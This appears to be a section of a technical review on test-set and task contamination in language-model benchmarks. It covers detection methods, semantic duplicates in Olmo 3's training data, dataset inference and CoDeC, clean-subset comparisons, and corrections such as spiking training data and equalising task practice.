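Li and Flanigan looked for task contamination by comparing how models performed on datasets released before and after developers collected the models' training data. They tested 12 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 16 classification datasets. The dataset came first in 136 of the model-dataset pairs and later in the other 56. For each pair, they checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label. Models beat it significantly more often when the dataset came first, both with and without examples in the prompt.

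Newer datasets could simply be harder. To limit this problem, Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models. On the remaining datasets, the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuned models was unrelated to the year of release (R² = 0.001).

Their most quoted result concerns 51 combinations of model and dataset in which the dataset was newer than the model's training data and the model showed no sign of knowing the task. The model beat the majority baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of them. This seems to suggest that the models had little few-shot ability without contamination, but the result is hard to interpret because of how the 51 combinations were selected.

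Li and Flanigan looked for signs of contamination by asking each model to write training examples for the task. They counted any example of the task as evidence, even if it wasn't in the dataset. A capable model may be able to invent an example without having seen the data, so this check can produce false positives. It excluded five of the 56 combinations, all with the three latest GPT-3 models. Many of the remaining combinations involved older models that had no instruction tuning and might have done badly on any new classification task.

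Li and Flanigan also searched the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models made from LLaMA. In five cases they found between 4 and 33 examples of the task, and the fine-tuned model beat LLaMA by an average of 10 points. In the 18 cases where they searched and found none, the fine-tuned model scored about 2 points lower than LLaMA on average. This fits their explanation, but the changes in those 18 cases ranged from −23 to +24 points, so five cases are weak evidence.

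Li and Flanigan described the date comparison as having high recall but low precision, meaning it would usually catch contamination but could also raise false alarms. *Test of Time* (2025) later cast doubt on the high recall. It reports that questions made from the same source material can show very different patterns before and after the cut-off, depending on how they were written. Questions that a language model wrote from papers known to be in the training data showed no drop after the cut-off, so the lack of a drop doesn't rule out contamination.

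*FIRE-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can rediscover scientific findings, shows why difficulty matters when comparing older and newer tasks. An agent using o4-mini scored 64.6 on easy tasks from before the model's cut-off and 42.1 on easy tasks from after it. On hard tasks, it scored 12.2 before and 20.1 after. Scores were not consistently higher on older tasks of the same difficulty, but with only 40 tasks, the comparison could have missed a moderate advantage.

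Comparing models with different cut-offs on one benchmark also makes it hard to separate contamination from ability, because newer models are more likely to have seen the benchmark and are usually better. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most benchmarks in its sample had no model old enough to serve as a clean reference. A stable effect of contamination appeared only with a benchmark released midway through the range of cut-offs, where models that could have seen it overlapped in ability with models that couldn't.

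### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

When developers publish their training data, researchers can search it directly. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) did this for Olmo 3 in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. The study's figures differ between versions, and those here are from the second, dated 10 November 2026.

The term "soft contamination" refers to training on semantic duplicates of test items. A training item is a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This definition covers reworded copies as well as more general problems with the same solution.

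They searched a 1% sample of the pre-training data and all the data from three later training stages, about 260 GB of text:

1. Turn every training item and test item into an embedding.
2. For each test item, find the most similar 0.1% of items in each of five training datasets.
3. Take either the closest 100 of these or a random 100.
4. Have a language model judge whether each one is a semantic duplicate.
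5. Have a stronger model check the pairs that the first one flagged.

The results for four benchmarks were very different:

| Benchmark | Contents | Found in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Short Python exercises | Semantic duplicates of 100% of the problems |
| CodeForces | Competition programming problems | Semantic duplicates of 75.9% of the problems |
| ZebraLogic | Logic grid puzzles | Exact duplicates of at least 49.5% of the puzzles |
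| MuSR | Murder mysteries with two suspects | No duplicates |

The usual filters would have caught few of the semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues applied published decontamination methods to the pairs they had confirmed as duplicates. The method used for Olmo 3 removed 5.8% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.1% of the MBPP pairs, and all the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

The figure for MBPP shows that the benchmark does not test whether a model can solve unfamiliar programming problems, but it is not evidence that the test itself leaked. One MBPP exercise, for example, is to flatten a nested list. Programmers do this often, so a large body of code will contain solutions even if nobody copied the benchmark.

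The CodeForces figure is less certain. Spiesberger and colleagues call it a lower bound because they searched only part of the data and their judge missed some duplicates. But it could be too high, because they checked up to 500 pairs per problem and counted a problem as duplicated if even one pair was flagged. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.3% of the pairs, about 78% of the problems would seem to have a duplicate even if none did.

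When checked against 190 hand-labelled pairs, the first judge wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of non-duplicates, a bound that is not precise enough to rule this out. The second judge presumably removed many of the errors. The share of problems whose closest match was a duplicate, 28.4%, is a safer figure because it depends on far fewer judgments.

The exact duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles were in the data for reinforcement learning, the last training stage. This data contained copies of at least 70% of the puzzles with a grid of 4 × 4 or larger. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during this stage. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the rise to training on the puzzles, which is probably part of the reason. However, the score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, where they found no duplicates, so other training evidently helped too. The Olmo developers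 have since corrected the error.

### Fine-tuning on duplicates of half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much duplicates raise scores, because finding them doesn't show the size of the effect. They split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. They then tested it on the original items of both halves and on a related benchmark.

They used other language models to make the semantic duplicates. For MuSR, whose mysteries come from a logical outline of clues, they wrote new stories from the same outline or changed branches that don't affect the solution. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced categories such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they reworded the exercises and wrote different Python solutions. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to write step-by-step reasoning for the training answers.

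The table gives the accuracy in percent:

| Training data | Half with duplicates | Untouched half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** | | | TrueDetective |
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates (most altered) | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| **ZebraLogic** | | | ARC-Challenge |
| None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
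| Semantic duplicates (paraphrases) | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| **MBPP** | | | HumanEval |
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, training raised accuracy on the held-out half of the mysteries by about 21 points, as much as on the other half. The model can't have remembered the answers to the held-out mysteries, so it must have learned something about solving this kind of mystery. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow generalization" if it extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

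MBPP and ZebraLogic showed a different pattern. Exact duplicates of MBPP exercises helped mostly with those same exercises, as expected from memorization. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic barely helped, and combining all three kinds of alteration lowered the score to about 28%. The ZebraLogic results are also harder to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles, including many in the "untouched" half.

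The evidence for weak transfer to related benchmarks is limited. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles.

HumanEval, a set of Python problems, matches MBPP much more closely, and the gain did transfer to it. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than it raised the score on either half of MBPP. One possible reason is that the new solutions had an explanatory comment above every line of code, which may have taught the model about programming in general.

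Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate training items with the most similar embeddings. This barely changed the MuSR score and lowered the ZebraLogic score to 22.9%. They concluded that similarity of topic alone does not explain the gains.

For MuSR, this comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from duplicates or from practising the task, because the training data contained nothing like its mysteries and the "similar" items therefore gave the model no practice with them. A better comparison would train the model on newly generated mysteries not based on any test item. If that also raised the score by about 21 points, the gain would come from practice, whether or not the training items were duplicates. The equal gains on both halves make this explanation quite likely. In Li and Flanigan's terms, the untouched half would then measure the effect of task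 contamination.

Either way, MuSR is no longer an unseen task for the model.

### Fine-tuning with a smaller share of duplicates

Training only on duplicates is unrealistic, so Spiesberger and colleagues also mixed them into ordinary fine-tuning data. They based the proportion on MBPP, where 40% of the most similar 0.1% of training items were duplicates. That gives 0.4 × 0.001, or about 4 duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training items.

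They applied this rate to MuSR. One copy of each model trained on 10,000 ordinary examples. For another copy, they replaced 500 of these with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the second copy led by these margins, in percentage points:

| Model | Mysteries with duplicates | Untouched mysteries |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
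| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

All six differences are statistically significant. The result for Olmo 3 on untouched mysteries is the weakest, because the two copies were indistinguishable after five passes. Part of the later gap arose because the copy without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Both Qwen models already showed a significant lead after five passes.

A third copy of each model trained on exact duplicates instead. On untouched mysteries, the Qwen models did about as well with exact duplicates as with semantic ones. Olmo 3 gained nothing from exact duplicates, although the difference between the two kinds of duplicate was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). A filter that removes only exact copies might therefore prevent little of the increase in scores.

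The MuSR experiment probably used a higher share of duplicates than would occur naturally. MBPP's test set has 257 exercises. At 4 duplicates per 10,000 items for each exercise, MBPP duplicates would make up about 10% of the training data if each matched only one exercise. That is implausible for a general corpus, so many of the items must match several exercises. In the MuSR experiment, by contrast, each duplicate matched only one mystery, and together they made up 5% of the data. MuSR also had no natural duplicates in Olmo 3's data, so the experiment shows how contamination could affect a benchmark of this kind, not how much it had raised Olmo 3's actual score.

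### Testing a model whose training data is secret

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for traces of a dataset in the model's behaviour. Each of the main methods depends on an assumption that can easily fail.

Likelihood tests use the probability that a model assigns to a text to judge whether the model was trained on it. The simplest test averages over all tokens. Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens, and another test adjusts for how well the compression program zlib shrinks the text. All of them assume that seen and unseen texts would be about equally predictable if the model had trained on neither. But a conventionally worded exam question can get a high probability even if the model has never seen it.

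Order tests compare the probability a model assigns to a dataset in its published order with the probability it assigns after shuffling. If the published order is more probable, the model has probably trained on the file. This assumes that the developers kept the items in order and that the order is otherwise arbitrary. The tests usually can't detect training on a collection, because its builders shuffle the examples.

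Dataset inference combines several likelihood scores over many items. A small classifier learns to weight the scores, and a statistical test then checks whether the weighted scores show stronger signs of training on the suspected dataset than on a reference set. The reference set must be unseen by the model and drawn from the same distribution, so that the two sets differ only in whether the model trained on them.

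Post-hoc dataset inference is meant for cases with no such reference set. A language model writes artificial continuations of the suspected texts to serve as the reference. The method then checks whether a classifier distinguishes real from artificial text better when given the likelihood scores along with the text than when given the text alone. It assumes that the artificial text closely resembles the real text.

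CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, measures whether examples help the model. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, describe it as follows:

1. Measure the average log-probability the model assigns to the tokens of one item.
2. Put another item from the same dataset in front of it and measure again.
3. Repeat this for every item and report the percentage for which the log-probability fell.

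Zawalski and colleagues assume that an extra example usually helps a model with an unfamiliar dataset but adds little, or even interferes, when the model has memorized the dataset. They treat a score above 80% as a warning sign rather than proof that the dataset was in the training data, because closely related data can have the same effect. When they fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the score also became high for MMLU questions that the model had not trained on.

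In the reported tests, CoDeC scored a randomly chosen seen dataset higher than a randomly chosen unseen one 99.9% of the time. The three likelihood tests did so 76% to 90% of the time; guessing would give 50%.

### How these tests did on models with known training data

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested both kinds of dataset inference and CoDeC on 25 models under more realistic conditions. They used small datasets, and the methods had to tell which split of a dataset a model had trained on. Only 201 of 335 results were correct. Adding up their tables by method gives these totals, with inconclusive results counted as wrong:

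| Method | Pythia models | OLMo 2 | Medical and Polish models | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 65 of 94 | 105 of 144 |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | Not tested | 25 of 47 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 46 of 94 | 71 of 144 |

Dataset inference did well on the Pythia models, where the seen and unseen texts came from the same sources. It failed on OLMo 2 because of distribution shift, meaning that the suspected data differed from the reference data for reasons unrelated to training. OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of the mathematics set GSM8K, but not on those of MMLU or the reading dataset DROP. The method flagged the training questions of all three in every model size, which produced six false alarms for MMLU and DROP. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that it detected differences in difficulty, style or construction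 between those two datasets' training and test questions.

Post-hoc dataset inference gave a positive result in only one of 15 tests on OLMo 2, the model on which it seems to do best. Always answering "not trained on" would have been right in 12 of those tests. The main problem was that the datasets were too small. A generator trained on only 2,000 texts wrote continuations that a classifier could easily tell from real ones. With a generator trained on nearly the full data, the method got 23 of 32 results right on the Pythia models instead of 12.

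In Zarzecki and colleagues' test, CoDeC flagged every split of the Pythia datasets, whether or not the model had trained on it, so exactly half of its answers were right. This is compatible with the 99.9% that Zawalski and colleagues reported, because they compared whole datasets that often differed greatly, such as scientific papers and recent benchmarks, while Zarzecki and colleagues compared two splits of the same dataset.

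Confusing the splits matters less when building a collection, because a model trained on either split has already seen the task. A high CoDeC score is therefore a good reason to look for another test task. A moderate score is harder to interpret, because some unseen datasets score as high as 60%.

A negative result is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen a dataset. Dataset inference missed the training split of the medical exam set MedQA in all seven medical models. Zarzecki and colleagues also applied the method to models with undisclosed training data. It flagged every family except Google's Gemma 3 on GSM8K's training questions, so they inferred that Gemma 3 had probably not trained on them. Lower CoDeC scores support this inference, but neither method is reliable enough to confirm it.

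Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out how many items a test needs. Let α be the share of the benchmark that the model has seen, and e the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. To detect contamination 80% of the time with a 5% rate of false alarms, a test needs about

(2.49 / (α × e))² items.

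If the model has seen 10% of a benchmark and e is 0.5, the contamination test needs about 2,500 items. With 250 items, as in the MuSR set, it could reliably detect contamination only if the model had seen at least 31% of them. The formula is a rough guide, since it was inaccurate in experiments when it called for few items. It also assumes that the reference items match the benchmark.

Shihab and colleagues recommend checking that match by training a classifier on the text alone. If it can distinguish the suspected items from the reference items, the two sets differ in ways unrelated to the tested model's training. All six of their initial comparisons failed this check because the seen and unseen texts came from different sources.

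## Measuring how much overlap changes a score

A search for overlap counts the shared items but doesn't show how many points they add to the score. A model can gain nothing on a test that shares half of its items with the training data, yet gain several points on one that shares a tenth. To measure the effect, a researcher has to estimate what the model would have scored if it hadn't seen those items.

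### The clean-subset comparison

The usual method is to remove every test item for which the search found a match and score the model again on the rest, the clean subset. Suppose 20% of the items in a test overlap with the training data. The model answers 90% of these correctly and 60% of the others. The reported score is

0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66%.

The clean score is 60%, six points lower. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the report on GPT-3, interprets a lower clean score as a sign of possible inflation. If the two scores are similar, it concludes that contamination had no significant effect.

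The six-point gap is not yet an estimate of inflation, because the overlapping items may be easier or harder than the rest. What matters is how the model would have done on those same items if it had never seen them. In each of these cases, the model answers 60% of the clean items correctly:

| Overlapping items, as measured | Same items if never seen | Gap between full and clean score | Actual inflation |
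|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 6 points | 1 point |
| 90% | 60% | 6 points | 6 points |
| 90% | 40% | 6 points | 10 points |
| 60% | 30% | 0 points | 6 points |

A gap of zero doesn't prove that overlap had no effect. In the last row, the overlapping items were hard, and memorization raised the model's score on them to the level of the rest. Search errors can also hide an effect. If the search misses many copies, the score on the "clean" subset is inflated too, and if it flags many unrelated items, the two groups become more alike.

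The search flagged 29% of PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, and GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean, unflagged items than on the full dataset. It must therefore have scored about 10 points higher on the flagged items than on the clean ones. For SQuAD 2.0, DROP and a third reading dataset, the search flagged more than 90% of the items, so the clean subsets were too small for a useful comparison.

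Wei and colleagues found that FLAN scored more than 1% lower on the clean subsets of PIQA and ReCoRD than on the full sets. Both tasks ask for the best continuation of a text, so training on the complete sentence can help even without a label. They also warned that the clean subset may not come from the same distribution as the full set.

The result also depends on the matching rule. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) used, for each dataset, the threshold that gave the largest significant gap between the full and clean scores. A bad threshold is then less likely to hide an effect, but picking the largest of several noisy estimates tends to exaggerate it. Even so, the paper reports virtually no effect for Natural Questions, where it counted 52% of the items as contaminated. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared n-gram rules on 13 benchmarks and seven models, and concluded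 that contamination may affect scores much more than developers had reported.

Matches also differ in their effect on scores. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) compared more than 20 models on clean and contaminated items, and distinguished matches on the input alone from matches on both input and answer. Models did not always score higher on contaminated items, but larger models seemed to benefit more from contamination.

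A gap can also arise by chance. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) describes a simple check that removes as many items at random as were flagged, repeats this 100 times, and counts how often the score falls as low as the clean score. On a test of 300 items with 60 flagged and a score of 66%, random removal typically changes the score by about 1.4 points, so a six-point drop would be very unlikely to occur by chance. But the check can't distinguish memorized items from easy ones, since removing either lowers the score.

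### Estimating the score without overlap

One way to deal with easy items is to compare seen and unseen items of equal difficulty. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes measuring an item's difficulty by the share of older models that answer it correctly. These models must predate the benchmark or have training data known not to include it. The researcher then resamples the seen and unseen items until the two groups are equally difficult. This works only if the older models are good enough to separate hard items from easy ones, because if they fail nearly everything, all the items look equally hard.

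A more direct solution is to train a second model the same way, but without the test items. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used such pairs, called the Hubble models, in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*. Each model they studied had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. The training text for one model in each pair also included test items, each randomly assigned between 0 and 256 copies. The other model's score shows how well the first would have done without them.

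In simulated tests of 500 items, 30% of the items were contaminated. When contamination was random, dropping the contaminated items recovered the correct score. When the contaminated items were mostly hard, dropping them left an easier test, so the estimate was too high. When the contaminated items were mostly easy, the uncorrected score was already nearly right, because the model would have answered them correctly anyway.

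A better correction for hard items keeps them in the test but replaces part of their score with a prediction. If p is the probability that an item is contaminated, c the predicted probability that an uncontaminated model would answer it correctly, and y the actual result (1 for right and 0 for wrong), the item counts as

p × c + (1 − p) × y.

For example, if the model answers correctly, p is 0.8 and c is 0.5, the item counts as 0.6 instead of 1.

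To calibrate p, a developer can "spike" the training data with a few test items, inserting each a known number of times. Ten such items were enough for a simple predictor. But the predictors could hardly recognize items that had appeared only once, ranking them above unseen items 52% to 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 64 or more copies, they were almost always right. Estimating c took far more data than calibrating p.

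Researchers without control over a model's training data can still estimate the effect of overlap by rewording the test items. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* compares accuracy on original items from four benchmarks with accuracy on paraphrases of them. Models deliberately trained on the test items scored 18.7 points higher on the originals than on the paraphrases, after a correction for the difficulty of the new wording. The correction matters because even models not trained on the test items scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases of HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations.

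Among 47 public models, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. A deliberately contaminated model added to the GSM8K ranking fell 17 places. These results suggest that memorized wording gave few of the public models an advantage over the others. However, most of those models date from 2024 or earlier, and the method does not detect knowledge that carries over to a paraphrase. Models trained on the paraphrases themselves showed no sign of contamination until researchers tested them on newly written items, where they scored 33 points lower than on the paraphrases.

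### Similar items in UnifiedQA's training data

Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023), in *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?*, applied the idea of comparing two models on the same items to a collection. They trained BART on UnifiedQA's training datasets and tested it on seven datasets it had not trained on. For each test item, they looked for the most similar training item, using embeddings of both the question and the answer:

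similarity = 100 × (similarity of the questions + similarity of the answers) / 2.

The question includes any passage or answer options, and both similarities are cosine similarities. Because the answers count too, a similar question with a different answer scores lower.

To choose a threshold, they read the ten most similar remaining pairs in each dataset at several candidate values. At 60, they found no pair in which remembering the training item would help. This limit is strict, because two items with identical answers stay under it only if their questions have a similarity below 0.2. As a further precaution, they kept only items whose answer shared no word with the most similar training item. They called these items "unmemorisable", meaning unlikely to be memorized from the training datasets, though pre-training data could still contain them.

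Of 13,769 test items, 2,534 (18%) passed both filters. Items with common answers, especially small numbers, were much more likely to be removed, so Hartill and colleagues excluded all items with numerical answers from DROP and its contrast set before filtering. DROP tests numerical reasoning, and this exclusion removed every question whose answer is a sum or a difference, leaving questions such as which team scored most.

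They also found and removed more than 800 exact duplicates within DROP's development set. Because these duplicates were all inside the test data, they leaked no answers, but they gave some questions extra weight.

The most similar pairs show how varied overlap can be:

| Test item | Most similar training item | Shared answer | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tool indicates air pressure? (QASC) | Which weather instrument measures air pressure? | barometer | 95.1 |
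| Which kind of household was second most common? (DROP) | What is the second-highest demographic for households? (SQuAD) | non-families | 94.4 |
| What was the score in a match between Bremen and Bilbao? (NewsQA) | What was the winning score in a match at Real Madrid's stadium? (SQuAD 2.0) | 3-0 | 88.1 |
| Will Seattle have more or less sulfur oxide in its air than St. Louis? (ROPES) | Were sulfonamides more or less toxic than another drug? (SQuAD) | less | 81.1 |

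Only the first pair is a true semantic duplicate. The second pair concerns two different places, and the third concerns two different matches. A model that repeats the old answer in these two cases is right by luck or because of a common pattern. Hartill and colleagues counted such cases as memorizable because they wanted to exclude any item that a model might get right without understanding its passage.

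Overlap was more obvious within the training datasets. BoolQ, RACE, ARC and OpenBookQA had identical or nearly identical items shared between their training and evaluation splits. This could inflate scores on the seen datasets, but it doesn't affect the seven unseen ones.

The clean-subset comparison would have been misleading here. On four of the seven datasets, the model scored higher on the unmemorisable items than on the full set. On DROP's contrast set, it scored 38.5 on those items and 32.0 overall. The filters may have left a different mix of questions, which is a simpler explanation than similar training items having made the model worse.

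### Adding two numerical datasets

Hartill and colleagues changed the training data and kept the test items the same, to avoid comparing different groups of questions. They trained a second version of the model with two more datasets, both generated by a program to teach simple numerical skills. One contains short passages with questions such as which team had the fewest field goal yards, and the other contains bare expressions, such as a request for the word with the smallest number beside it.

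They trained each version three times and compared the averages on the unmemorisable items. All scores are F1 or accuracy, in percent:

| Dataset | Items | Without the numerical data | With it | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 652 | 41.7 | 45.5 | 3.8 (0.5 to 7.0) |
| ROPES | 197 | 41.9 | 52.6 | 10.7 (4.8 to 16.7) |
| DROP contrast set | 110 | 38.5 | 42.2 | 3.7 (−3.6 to 10.9) |
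| NewsQA | 759 | 53.4 | 51.4 | −2.0 (−5.8 to 1.8) |
| PIQA | 588 | 60.3 | 60.4 | 0.1 (−4.8 to 4.9) |
| CommonsenseQA | 129 | 60.7 | 61.0 | 0.3 (−10.2 to 10.8) |
| QASC | 99 | 36.4 | 33.7 | −2.7 (−9.9 to 4.5) |

Hartill and colleagues report the significant gains as relative changes, 9.0% for DROP and 25.7% for ROPES. ROPES questions require applying a general principle to a situation, and their answers are often words such as "more" or "less", so practice in comparing quantities could plausibly help. The other five changes were not significant, but some of their intervals are very wide. The intervals for CommonsenseQA and QASC include both gains and losses of several points.

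This design tests both versions on the same questions, so a difference in difficulty can't produce the gain. Both versions also start from the same BART model, so they were pre-trained on the same data. The researchers could therefore compare them without access to that data.

The experiment tests whether two extra training datasets still improve UnifiedQA's results on items whose answers they are unlikely to have revealed. It doesn't measure how much overlap had raised the model's scores. On the full DROP set, the gain was 6.3 points, which implies a gain of about 7 points on the items outside the unmemorisable subset, compared with 3.8 points within it. Memorization may explain the difference, but the items most like the new training data may also benefit most from practice, even if the model remembers no answers.

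The gain also doesn't show that the model can learn an unfamiliar kind of task. The numerical data came from earlier work on improving DROP scores, and the passages use similar vocabulary and require similar reasoning. In his thesis, *Teaching Smaller Language Models To Generalise To Unseen Compositional Questions*, Hartill (2024) concludes that a smaller model can go beyond simple memorization on challenging questions. The experiment supports that conclusion, but the model may still have practised the skill extensively on other texts.

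The similarity score also does not account for memorized training examples that lower a model's test score. In other work, Hartill and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the training data, and the model improved on test questions that resembled the removed examples but had different answers. Overlap can therefore raise a model's score on some items and lower it on others, and these effects may partly cancel out in the overall score.

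### Putting copies of a test set into pre-training

A controlled experiment can vary the amount of overlap directly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They pre-trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with full solutions, or about 1.4 million tokens. They trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies, on 20 tokens per parameter.

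With up to 10 copies, the models solved almost nothing, like the uncontaminated models. Scores jumped at around 100 copies, and the most contaminated models solved nearly all of the problems. If the copies count towards the token budget, 100 of them make up about 20% of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest model's. The 100-copy threshold therefore can't be applied to models trained on trillions of tokens.

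The models had memorized the solutions word for word. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to 0.04% or less in every case they list. In the fine-tuning experiments on Olmo 3, by contrast, training on duplicates of some MuSR mysteries also helped the models solve others. The Olmo 3 models were more than 20 times larger and could already solve many of the mysteries, which may explain the difference.

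Contamination left a trace even when scores were low. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the loss on the reference solutions, which is lower when the model assigns their text a higher probability. They used the uncontaminated models to predict the lowest loss that any amount of computing could achieve on clean data. Almost every model trained on at least one copy of the test had a loss below that limit. The limit is extrapolated from five small models, so its exact value is uncertain. But the models had clearly learned something about the test long before they could reproduce complete solutions.

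Further training can weaken this memorization. When the researchers trained the models for up to 16 times as long on new text, the loss on the test solutions rose in heavily contaminated models and fell in clean ones. Fine-tuning on MATH's training problems also lowered the test loss of models trained on fewer than 10 copies and raised it for those trained on more.

In 14 of 17 conditions, fine-tuning reduced the contaminated models' loss on altered problems they had never seen, so they were learning mathematics from the training problems. They were also forgetting the test solutions, and this had the larger effect on the original test. In a collection, upstream training could have the same effects on a base model that has memorized a task the collection treats as unseen. The comparison with direct fine-tuning would then underestimate the benefit of upstream training or even make the training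 appear harmful.

The effect of overlap on a score also depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most probable next token, and higher temperatures make the choice more random. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with little contamination but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Memorized solutions are fragile because one wrong token can keep the model from reproducing the rest.

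Raising the temperature reduced accuracy most on long solutions. If a model has a 99% chance of choosing each memorized token, it reproduces a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution less than 2% of the time. In the experiment, the largest model with 316 copies lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and nearly all of it at 400 tokens. Most tasks in the collections discussed here have answers of a few words, so a higher temperature would protect them much less.

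Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the widely used program that scored the answers marked only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions as correct. This error is larger than most estimates of contamination. Running the reference answers through the scoring program is an easy way to catch such problems.

### Practice on the task's format

A model can have an advantage without having seen a single test item, because it has practised the same kind of task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this with 56 base models. They chose November 2023 as a dividing line because reports on models from about then began to mention instruction data and question-answering formats in pre-training. To compare older and newer models fairly, they fitted the equation

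A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C the amount of computing used in pre-training and r the accuracy of guessing. The constant c marks the point at which models start to beat guessing, and α is the rate of improvement after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing.

The newer models' advantage over older ones was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on the mathematics set GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The advantage shrank to half a point on both because the older models, which had often scored no better than guessing, caught up.

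This could also have happened if the newer models had memorized test items, so they changed the format of two other tests while keeping the items the same. The usual version of ARC and HellaSwag uses rank classification without listing the options in the input. In the altered version, the model sees all the options and has to choose one, as in MMLU:

| Test | Usual version | Multiple-choice version | Multiple-choice version after equal practice |
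|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, hard part | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The table gives the newer models' advantage in points. If they led only because they had learned more of the answers, they should have led in both versions. The reverse experiment, scoring MMLU without showing the options, reduced their lead to 0.8 points. Much of the apparent progress on MMLU therefore came from practice in answering multiple-choice questions.

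The extra fine-tuning also changed the rankings. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 for the amount of computing they used, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed about the same trend.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, including MNLI, QNLI, BoolQ and WinoGrande. They measured agreement between the rankings from two benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The training raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks ordered about 88% of model pairs the same way on average, up from about 76%.

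Greater agreement doesn't prove that the new rankings are more accurate for every purpose. They measure how well a model can perform after training on up to 50,000 examples of the task, which is useful to someone who plans to adapt a model. Training on that many examples would defeat the purpose of a few-shot benchmark. Giving every model the same training also can't remove the advantage of a model that has memorized the test answers.

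The choice of practice data is another difficulty. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four mathematics datasets. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems differed by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They also point out that MMLU's practice set consists mostly of reading comprehension, although the test is about knowledge.

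They propose practising on the test questions themselves, without the answers:

1. Train the model by reinforcement learning on one labelled example, so that it learns the format.
2. Let it answer each test question several times, and reward the answers that agree with its own majority.
3. Score the trained model on the test.

With this method, swapping the one labelled example for another changed the result by less than a point. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The scores were nearly the same.

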